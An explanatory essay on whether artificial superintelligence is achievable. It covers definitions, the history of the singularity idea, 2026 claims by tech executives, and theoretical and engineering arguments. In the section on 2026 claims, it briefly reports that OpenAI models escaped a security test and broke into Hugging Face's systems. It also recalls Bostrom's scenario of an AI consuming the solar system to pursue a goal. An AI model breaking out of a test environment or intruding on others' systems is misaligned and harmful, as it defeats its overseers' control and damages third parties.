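# Whether superintelligence is achievable, and whether engineers should aim only at what is feasible

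## What is claimed, and what the critics deny

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than human beings in virtually every field of thought. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether anyone can build it, and several of the largest technology companies now name it as a goal. Some of their leaders expect it within a few years, and a few said in 2026 that it had already arrived. Critics reply that this expectation comes more from culture and commerce than from technical evidence. Some critics conclude that engineers should build systems with defined, attainable purposes instead of pursuing superintelligence.

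### The terms

Much of the disagreement is about what the terms mean. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives definitions precise enough to dispute. It uses *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) for a system that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Current models already beat people at many things, so the first AGI would be far above the median on many tasks and near it on the rest.

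*Artificial superintelligence* (ASI, or just superintelligence) is a much higher bar. On virtually any task, an ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on that single problem, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The hypothetical experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because with better tools they could first build a superintelligence and then hand it the problem. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, don't qualify because each excels in only one domain. A machine equal to a good specialist in every field at once would also fall short, though Genewein and colleagues grant that one could call it a form of superintelligence.

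Other people define AGI differently, and some of their definitions are very easy to meet. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI already existed. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he meant an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

In *recursive self-improvement*, AI contributes to AI research, so each generation helps make a better one. A weak form has plausibly begun, for instance where models produce or select training data for their successors. An *intelligence explosion* is the strong form, in which progress keeps accelerating without more human effort.

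In the strict sense, borrowed from mathematics, a *singularity* is the point at which a growing quantity becomes infinite in finite time. Under exponential growth, a quantity doubles at a fixed interval. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises as the quantity rises. If the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, the total time 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches two years, so infinitely many doublings fit within two years and the quantity becomes infinite. No physical process gets that far. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems friction typically slows growth long before the singular point and bends the curve into an S. In everyday use, the word more loosely means any change driven by AI that is too fast for people to follow.

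### How developers make present models

The dispute centres on large language models, programs that produce text and computer code and can operate other software. Developers build them in stages. In pretraining, a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights) predicts each next word in an enormous body of text from the words before it. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely next time. The network learns a good deal of grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning because they help it predict. Engineers track its progress with perplexity, a score that falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen.

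The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A computer can often mark these tasks, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. Because this stage rewards results and needs no human examples, it could in principle let a model surpass the people who wrote its training text. Finally, developers can use extra computation when the model is run, so that it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps or tries several approaches before settling on an answer. All of this requires *compute*, the amount of calculation, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Scaling* means improving models by using more compute, more data and larger networks.

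A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed after training. The model can keep notes and reread them, but it does not learn from last month's work as an employee would. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compared a current AI to a brilliant and highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The two sides disagree about whether this defect is minor or a fundamental limit.

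### Sixty years of the idea, and of doubt

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would follow. Good thought humanity would then need to invent nothing further, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how to control it. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still uses Good's argument as a standard for judging present claims.

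The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied the word *singularity* to this prospect in a 1993 essay. The term goes back to John von Neumann in the 1950s, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Vinge expected the runaway to move faster than any earlier technical revolution, and he stressed that the event that set it off might surprise even the researchers. He thought nobody could predict the future beyond that point, because whatever shaped it would no longer be human.

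Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, brought the idea to a general audience, mainly with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted human-level machine intelligence by about 2029 and a merging of human and machine intelligence by about 2045. Unlike Good, he expected people to join the machines rather than fall behind them. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned attention from the date to the danger. In one of his scenarios, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls, a harmless goal becomes dangerous entirely because of the AI's power. People ask the AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and it converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so.

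The idea has had doubters from the start. In 1965, the year of Good's paper, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He reviewed programs for games, translation and problem-solving that had made quick early progress and then stalled. He argued that human intelligence rests on a sense of context and relevance that nobody could write down as rules, so success on easy problems did not mean that programs would succeed on hard ones. Part of his argument is now dated, because today's models learn from data instead of following handwritten rules. His warning about extrapolating from early success is still part of the debate.

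### Five questions that come apart

People who ask whether superintelligence is coming tend to combine five questions: whether it is possible in principle, practical on real hardware, reachable with present methods, near, and worth aiming at. Answering yes to one does not settle the next.

Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that machine intelligence would stall at or near the human level, at least where many copies work together. They also say that diminishing returns or hard limits on compute might determine how far it gets. A reader could accept both statements and conclude that superintelligence is possible but will always be too expensive to build. The extreme case is what they call universal AI, an agent that by definition has the highest average score across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Theorists can define this agent exactly, but no computer can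 run it.

A critic can also accept that the resources are available but doubt the method. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, observed in November 2026 that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while companies with billions of hours of driving data still have no "level-5" car, one that drives itself everywhere and in all conditions. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) includes replies from readers. One said that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That is fair, but 17 years is about 150,000 hours, still thousands of times less than the machines have had. Another made the stronger point that driverless taxis already carry passengers. This suggests that level 5 is too strict a test of usefulness, but it does not explain why the machines need so much more data.

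Someone can trust present methods and still expect a long wait for superintelligence. If each equal step in capability takes several times as much compute as the step before, even exponential growth in compute yields only slow, linear progress. Marcus also expects a wait, though he has much less faith in the methods. He calls large language models "deeply flawed imitators" and thinks the gains from scaling have begun to fade. He writes that superintelligence may come someday, but most likely not this decade.

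The political debate shows most clearly that whether superintelligence is near is a separate question from whether it is desirable. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw building or using a superintelligence, according to Common Dreams. Two months later Representative Yassamin Ansari, who also wants a ban, said that action could not wait until 2027. All three take the technology seriously and oppose it. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in the same Common Dreams article, is just as alarmed about the industry, but she sees no risk that superintelligence is coming. She thinks the danger lies with the people who control the software that already exists.

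Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the comparison from which all five questions start. In remarks that The Week reprints, they say humans and machines cannot be placed on a single scale, because AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. The definition in *From AGI to ASI* partly meets this objection because it needs no common scale. A system that outperformed experts on virtually all tasks would qualify, however alien its workings. The objection does undermine claims about how close machines are to AGI, such as the claim of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that he is "70 to 80%" of the way there.

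### The claims of 2026

In June 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguished from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. The next month Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said superintelligence was "now in sight", citing what he called glimpses of AI systems improving themselves (Jackson, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is ‘Now in Sight’*).

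In 2026 several of them began speaking of the singularity in the present tense. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* gives the sequence. On 20 May Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity" and described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. On 22 July Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, posted "We are in the Singularity". Three days later Altman said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity", and predicted that it would be "hugely positive" for the world, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

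Most of the researchers journalists then consulted disagreed with Altman. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed his own claim, since Altman had said a month earlier that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He added that crossing into a singularity might resemble falling into a black hole, where the traveller notices nothing at the boundary. If he is right, people inside a singularity could not confirm or refute Altman's claim by looking around.

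Marcus objected that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined "singularity", so he considered three possible meanings. If it means growth beyond human control, he argued, it has not happened, because people can still switch the systems off, and a human at OpenAI launched the test that ended at Hugging Face. The merger of humans and machines that Kurzweil described has clearly not happened either. Good's machine would have to match the best humans at everything, and Marcus judged that current AI could do at most two of the ten hard tasks in his bet with the researcher Miles Brundage. He thought Hassabis's word "foothills" was safer.

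Marcus's complaint about definitions is sound, and neither Altman nor Musk answered it in July. The individual tests vary in strength. Marcus himself made the count of two in ten, and the ability to switch a system off matters less if, as he says, greed keeps people from using it. He also regards outlandish claims as part of a chief executive's job, which may be true but doesn't affect whether a given claim is correct.

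Musk's dates are hard to reconcile. In July he announced the singularity, on 31 August he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, and in November he declared that superintelligence was here. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compared the August prediction with a similar forecast from 2024 that had failed.

The debate followed an announcement on 20 November by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's model. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann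 Hypothesis* (2026) reported. Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end.

On 22 November, Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. His post named no model and offered no specific evidence, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes. Under the definition in *From AGI to ASI*, the proof cannot establish his claim because mathematics is only one field, and AlphaGo fell short for the same reason. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If it holds, he reached the same result by himself. The AI result is still remarkable, since Terence Tao, among the most eminent living mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted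 proof might come in 2050.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a longer statement on the same day as Musk's post, and he did give an argument for his claim that "Superintelligence is arriving" (Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in a leading American school mathematics competition. Wang held that these problems already demanded more raw intellect than most people's daily work, but that models still lacked context, knowledge of particular fields and practical execution. By his account, two years of work on those gaps brought large advances in coding, cybersecurity and agents. He concluded that, now that a model has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

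The argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to intelligence in general. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof does not extend far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding, so a model could settle the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. The argument also lists experimentation among the things left over, although it makes up much of science.

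Wang called it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to develop it safely, and he rejected any "handover" of society to AI, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed with Wang's essay but noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop.

By the end of the month the heads of the two leading laboratories were arguing about limits. On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, announced that it would delay pretraining a new model by at least six weeks. He also asked Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train successors, The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. Hours later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for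 evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wrote that they would rather never build it than surrender human control. Altman conceded that this was "not a natural position" for him, in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

He and Brockman propose to set the thresholds largely by perplexity, which they describe as their closest approximation to a model's IQ, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity ranks models by how well they predict text. A limit on how far machines may exceed people requires a single scale that ranks both, and Riemer and Peter deny that such a scale exists.

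## Theoretical arguments about whether superintelligence is possible

The question of whether superintelligence is possible in principle depends less on the state of the industry than the other four questions do. If physics, mathematics or the theory of computation ruled out a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything, no amount of money or engineering could produce one. Most of the arguments on both sides are older than large language models, some by decades.

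### The case for possibility

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the case that superintelligence is possible. He argued that a brain is a physical system whose behaviour follows from that of its parts, so a simulation that reproduced those parts in enough detail would behave as the brain does. A computer running it would then be as capable as the person it copied. Chalmers set aside whether the computer would be conscious, because the argument concerns only what the system can do. He also argued from evolution. Blind variation and selection produced human intelligence, so engineers, who can plan ahead, ought to be able to produce it too.

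Evolution shows that intelligence is possible, but it is much weaker evidence about how hard intelligence is to make. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that observers can exist only on planets where intelligence evolved. They would therefore find that evolution had produced intelligence on their own planet, even if this had been extremely unlikely.

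The argument from simulation also assumes that a computer can in principle simulate any physical process that uses finite resources. Genewein and colleagues call this conjecture widely accepted, though not entirely undisputed. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, raised a practical difficulty in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog, The Technium. All computers are equivalent if they have unlimited memory and time, but no real computer has either. A simulation that took a century to produce one second of thought would be useless. Kelly concludes that only something very like brain tissue could think very like a human at a human pace. He may be right, but a superintelligence doesn't have to think like a human. Chess programs beat grandmasters without simulating human thought, and Kelly himself considers AI's main asset to be that it thinks differently from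 people.

A copied brain would only match its original, so the argument also depends on human ability not being the upper limit. The brain's biological constraints give some reason to think it isn't. A baby's head has to pass through the birth canal, and the adult brain runs on about 20 watts and sends signals along nerve fibres at no more than about 120 metres a second. Evolution stopped adding ability when more no longer led to more surviving offspring, and there is no reason why intelligence itself should reach its limit at the same point.

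Kelly argues that reason should be finite because temperature, speed and space are, and he asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the limit. But a finite limit could be at any level, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were exactly at the level of the first species able to ask about it. Machines already surpass people in some individual skills, as Kelly says of arithmetic and memory. Nobody knows how far above the human level the limit is.

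Going beyond human-level intelligence also requires a method that engineers can keep improving, which Chalmers called an extendible method. Having children is not extendible, because repeating the process produces another ordinary human. Chalmers doubted that brain simulation would be extendible either. He thought machine learning was more promising, because people who had used it to reach human-level AI could probably improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

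The last part of the case is that digital systems have advantages simply because they are digital. Genewein and colleagues list six, which grow as computers improve. A digital system can take in several books in seconds. It can think faster when it has faster or more numerous processors, and it can hold far more in working memory than a person can. It can move from one machine to another. Its owners can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and can pause or restore the copies. If the copies are alike, each can also pass on the changes that training made to its weights, so that all of them learn from one copy's experience.

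A rough calculation shows why copying matters so much. Suppose a laboratory had one system as good as a competent expert and could run 100,000 copies at ten times human speed. In a year, the copies would do a million expert-years of work. The benchmark in the definition from *From AGI to ASI* is roughly 30,000 people working for a decade, or 300,000 expert-years. The copies would match that amount of labour in under four months, even if none of them were more capable than a competent expert.

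More labour does not guarantee more insight, however, because 100,000 copies of one system all have the same blind spots. Genewein and colleagues accept that running more copies doesn't make any single copy more intelligent. They treat organising the copies to do together what none could do alone as a separate, open problem. They also report a worry of Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, that machines may never form the compact, abstract models of the world that people do. People are forced to form these models because they can take in and give out information only slowly, and a machine without that bottleneck may never need them. Training on human writing seems to pass some of these models on to machines, but it is unclear whether it passes on enough.

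### A definition of intelligence that leaves people out

All these comparisons use human beings as the standard. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that doesn't. Both also helped write *From AGI to ASI*, which takes its notion of a continuum of intelligence from their work.

They start with an agent that acts in an environment. After each action the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. A game of noughts and crosses fits this description, and so do a stock market and a conversation with another agent, as long as a computer could in principle generate them. The agent's score is

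Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale that never exceeds one. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much. Simple tasks dominate the average, but every computable task contributes something.

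Hutter's AIXI, which *From AGI to ASI* calls "universal AI", is the agent with the highest possible score. At every step, it considers all the programs that could be generating its observations, discards those that contradict what it has observed so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. It calculates the average reward that the remaining programs predict for each possible plan, then takes the first action of the best plan. AIXI explores without a separate rule for curiosity, because pulling a lever whose effect is uncertain has value if the knowledge could bring later rewards. It stops experimenting once it is sure enough of the effect.

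AIXI is an upper bound because it maximises the score itself, which is a weighted average of performance across environments. Other agents can still do better in particular environments. For example, a chess program will beat AIXI at chess if AIXI is new to the game.

No computer can run AIXI. It would have to determine which of the infinitely many candidate programs eventually produce an output and which run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this. But programmers can approximate it. Hutter's simplified version considers only programs up to *l* bits long that run for at most *t* steps. Each decision takes time of the order of *t* · 2^*l*, so allowing one more bit doubles the time. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), by Joel Veness and colleagues, describes an approximation that needs less computation. The program learned to play a simplified Pac-Man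 and a poker game with three cards.

The mathematics supports the claim that intelligence, on one reasonable definition, has no natural limit at the human level. However, Genewein and colleagues write that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of compute for only linear gains. They also write that a network trained to predict enormous amounts of text resembles the predictive part of AIXI, and that a developer could add planning to it. On that basis, they think the current approach to AI might reach superintelligence without a fundamental theoretical obstacle, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

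A deeper weakness of the measure is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and a perverse choice can make bizarre environments count as simple. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that such choices can make AIXI behave very badly, and concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective. An ordinary programming language probably gives sensible rankings, but the measure still depends on human judgement about which environments are simple.

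### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Many critics would reject the formula before reaching that difficulty, because they deny that one number could describe a mind. Kelly compares the usual picture of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, which ran from fish through reptiles and other mammals to humans. Biologists abandoned that ladder because every living species has been evolving for equally long. He challenges anyone to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. On this view, "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Machines will be better at some kinds of thinking and worse at others, and engineers will always have to trade one ability against another.

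The psychologist Steven Pinker revived the objection in September 2026, when he declined a public debate with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most stories of AI catastrophe "preposterous". In a passage that Alexander quotes in his reply, he objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. Any intelligent system, he argues, is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. Pinker returned to the dispute in November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

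In his reply to the open letter, Alexander argues that the case for superintelligence needs no theory of intelligence. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that later versions will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why improvement should stop just short of the human level. He also thinks the evidence for a general factor of intelligence is better than critics allow. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found similar patterns within and between animal species. He says Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found such a pattern in language models too, with a single factor explaining about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores.

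That last figure is weak evidence that a single thing called intelligence is rising. Developers have given successive models more compute and more data on every subject at once, so their scores would rise together even if the underlying skills had nothing in common. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age. This hardly matters for Alexander's forecasting, which requires only that the scores rise together.

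Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* makes a narrower objection about measurement. Sam Altman has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, and the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner has likened successive models to a preschooler, a schoolchild and a clever teenager. Both claims need a scale on which equal steps stand for equal amounts. Temperature has such a scale, but finishing places in a race don't, because first and second may be a second or an hour apart. The essay also cites Legg and Hutter's collection of some 70 expert definitions of intelligence, no two of which quite agreed.

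This is a fair criticism of Altman's formula, and of any curve that claims to show AI a fixed distance from human intelligence. It doesn't apply to the definition in *From AGI to ASI*, which needs no common scale. Alexander defends everyday comparisons of intelligence by citing a 2017 parody paper by Ben Garfinkel and others, which argues that "super-sized machines" are impossible. Like intelligence, size is not a single quantity. A snake is long and thin, and a bubble has a large surface with almost nothing inside. A cruise ship is still bigger than a person, even though in some cases it makes no sense to ask which of two things is bigger.

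The parody refutes the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but it can't show that anyone will build such a machine. A machine might keep getting better on average while a few of its abilities stopped improving below the human level. Alexander replies that continued improvement will eventually raise even the weakest abilities above that level, but this assumes that every ability keeps improving.

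Kelly's claim about trade-offs is the one part of his argument that could still limit superintelligence, and AIXI theory partly supports it. Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised program may beat AIXI on any fixed set of tasks. The general agent wins only in the limit, as the set grows broader. But the definition of superintelligence allows a collective of millions of instances instead of one general mind, and those instances could be specialists. Kelly grants that machines as a class already beat human bodies at every physical feat, though no single machine does. A class of thinking machines that worked together under one system would meet the definition.

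### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A different objection is that the mind does something no computer can. It rests on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. For any consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore never proves G, so G is true.

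The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that Gödel's theorem shows the mind is not a machine. He reasoned that any machine proposed as a model of the mind corresponds to some formal system. A mathematician can see that the system's Gödel sentence, G, is true, but the machine can't prove it, so the mathematician is not that machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that human understanding depends on physics that no computer can simulate, possibly the collapse of the quantum wave function. If so, the assumption that a computer could simulate a human brain is false.

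Hilary Putnam had already given the standard reply in 1960. The mathematician knows only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. To beat the machine, she must know that the system is consistent, and nobody could know this about a system as complicated as a human mind. Mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege believed his axioms for arithmetic were sound until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

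Penrose replied that he meant the settled, carefully checked beliefs of the mathematical community, not one person's mistakes. Even so, a brain might follow a sound procedure whose soundness no human could verify. Penrose thought this implausible, but Gödel's theorem doesn't exclude it. Gödel claimed less than Lucas did. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems the mind can never solve. He hoped the first was true but did not claim to have proved it.

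Even if Penrose is right, his argument would not rule out machines surpassing people at medicine, engineering and even most mathematics, because a machine can fail to recognise certain special truths and still outperform people at everything else. The Riemann proof of November 2026 shows how little these truths matter in practice. Its 17 million lines are a derivation within a single formal system, the kind of system Lucas thought too weak to capture the mind. If brains do exploit some unknown physics, engineers could in principle build devices that exploit it too.

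### A proof that learning is intractable

Some critics accept that thinking may be computation but object to how engineers try to reproduce it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues claim to prove that no machine can learn human-like behaviour from data in a feasible time. They count a running time as feasible if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube.

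"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in better conditions than any real one. She can use any learning method, existing or future, and her data contain no errors. In the formal version, a situation is a string of *n* bits, and some of the possible behaviours in each situation count as human-like. Ingenia draws examples of situations with human-like behaviours from a fixed probability distribution. Her task is to find a program, no longer than a given limit K, that will choose human-like behaviours in new situations from the same distribution.

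The program has to do only slightly better than random guessing, which succeeds 25% of the time if a quarter of the available behaviours would pass as human-like. The margin over guessing can shrink as situations get longer, provided it doesn't shrink too fast.

The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to this problem would give a fast solution to others that computer scientists believe to be hard. It uses an intermediate problem that van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets a source of examples and a guarantee that either some program within the size limit reproduces the behaviour perfectly or no such program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver must decide which is true. Van Rooij and colleagues use a 2022 theorem by Shuichi Hirahara to show that Perfect-vs-Chance is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, which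 contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as fitting a timetable to a list of constraints.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. She could conclude that the perfect case holds if the program beat guessing, and that the chance case probably does otherwise. Repeating the test would make errors rare. She would then have a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, and so for everything in NP. Almost all theorists believe that no such method exists, even one that may use random choices and occasionally err, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, Ingenia's fast learning method can't exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues add that real engineers must be worse off than Ingenia, because they have worse data and fewer methods.

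Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), objecting to an assumption about the distribution of the examples. The reduction needs a learner that can handle any distribution, including ones that encode the hardest problems in NP. Human behaviour produces particular, highly regular distributions, and the proof gives no argument that these are among the hard ones. Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to specify the distribution. They would also have to account for every real learning system's built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others, which may happen to suit the data.

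Guerzhoy's objection seems to refute the conclusion about AI, though not the theorem. Nothing in the formal problem is specific to human beings. If "human-like behaviours" were replaced with "correct labels for photographs", the same proof would show that learning to recognise cats is intractable, yet programs do it well. Similarly, finding a protein's lowest-energy fold is NP-hard even in simplified models, but AlphaFold accurately predicts the shapes of most natural proteins because evolution has produced a narrow and regular selection of proteins.

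The proof covers approximate success, very generously defined, but not approximate success on the data that actually occur. This low bar makes the pessimistic reading harder to defend, because language models already choose plausible continuations of human conversation far more often than guessing would. A defender could answer that the theorem describes what happens as situations grow without limit, so no finite example refutes it. That is correct, but for the same reason the theorem can't rule out any particular machine of finite size.

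The result also applies only to making systems humanlike. AlphaGo surpassed human players after training partly on games against itself. Its task was to win, whether or not its moves looked human. Within these limits, the result agrees with the lesson of AIXI that no computationally feasible learner can handle every possible environment, so a practical one must suit the environment it is in. Evolution has fitted brains to their environments, but experiments will have to show how well current methods fit theirs.

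### Limits on any intelligence

Some limits apply to every mind, however capable. Physics sets several, including the speed of light and a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but the limits that affect problem-solving most directly are those on prediction, search and gathering evidence. Genewein and colleagues conclude from such limits that superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Because the same limits apply to the human experts it would have to beat, they do not show that superintelligence is impossible, though critics sometimes argue that they do.

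In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends useful prediction by only ten days. Greater intelligence can't remove this limit, because reasoning can't supply the missing information about the starting conditions. A more intelligent forecaster can still get closer to the limit than others do. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a machine-learning program for weather forecasting, beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures its developers tested in 2023.

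Search is difficult for a different reason, because the number of possibilities can explode. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 60 quadrillion routes to choose from, and no known method is fast for every such problem. But these are mostly worst-case results. In 2006, researchers proved which route was shortest through 85,900 points in a chip-design problem. The limit would constrain an AI that needed the exact optimum every time, but it might hardly affect one that needed only a very good answer most of the time.

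The difficulty of the worst cases is less certain than it used to be. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve one standard type of logical puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. If a refutation held up, hard search problems would be easier than most theorists expected, though possibly still far from easy, and it would not refute the assumption behind van Rooij's theorem. Code-breaking is also a poor example of a permanent barrier, because nobody has proved that the usual codes are hard to break. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that American agencies and several large technology companies have urged a rapid change to new forms of encryption after recent advances in cryptography.

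Pinker and Kelly are most convincing when they write about evidence. In the passage Alexander quotes, Pinker insists that knowledge of the world comes only through observation and experiment. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that no mind could work out how cells age by reading all the existing literature on ageing, because the literature doesn't contain the necessary data. Someone has to run the experiments, many of which give contradictory results and call for more experiments. A cleverer scientist would choose better experiments, and she could run many at once and replace some with simulations. But she couldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

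The definition in *From AGI to ASI* requires a superintelligence to beat its human rivals in perhaps a tenth of the time. This is a small problem for tasks whose length depends on how fast patients fall ill or mice grow old, because no system could speed them up that much. The definition must either exclude such tasks, relying on the word "virtually", or count only the time spent thinking. Superintelligence remains possible on either reading, but a machine that met the standard might still take decades to cure a disease. Genewein and colleagues do not claim that it would find a cure at all. They write that the known limits do not make it easy to determine whether a particular feat, such as halting ageing, is achievable.

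## Engineering analyses of hardware, energy and data

Even if theory permits superintelligence, building it might take more chips, electricity or data than anyone can supply. *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a December 2025 blog post by Tim Dettmers, makes the fullest argument that it would. Dettmers teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and is known for methods that store a model's weights in fewer bits, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) explains that by August 2024 he thought this research was reaching diminishing returns, and that he left it to work on coding agents.

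### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers begins by pointing out that computation is physical. A chip has to bring data together and then do arithmetic on them. Smaller transistors have greatly reduced the resources needed for arithmetic, but by his account the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. For example, all three levels of cache, which hold data ready for use inside a processor, use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because signals have further to travel. Memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. Designers could easily fit in enough arithmetic circuits for 10 exaflops, or ten billion billion operations a second, but no memory could supply them with data fast enough.

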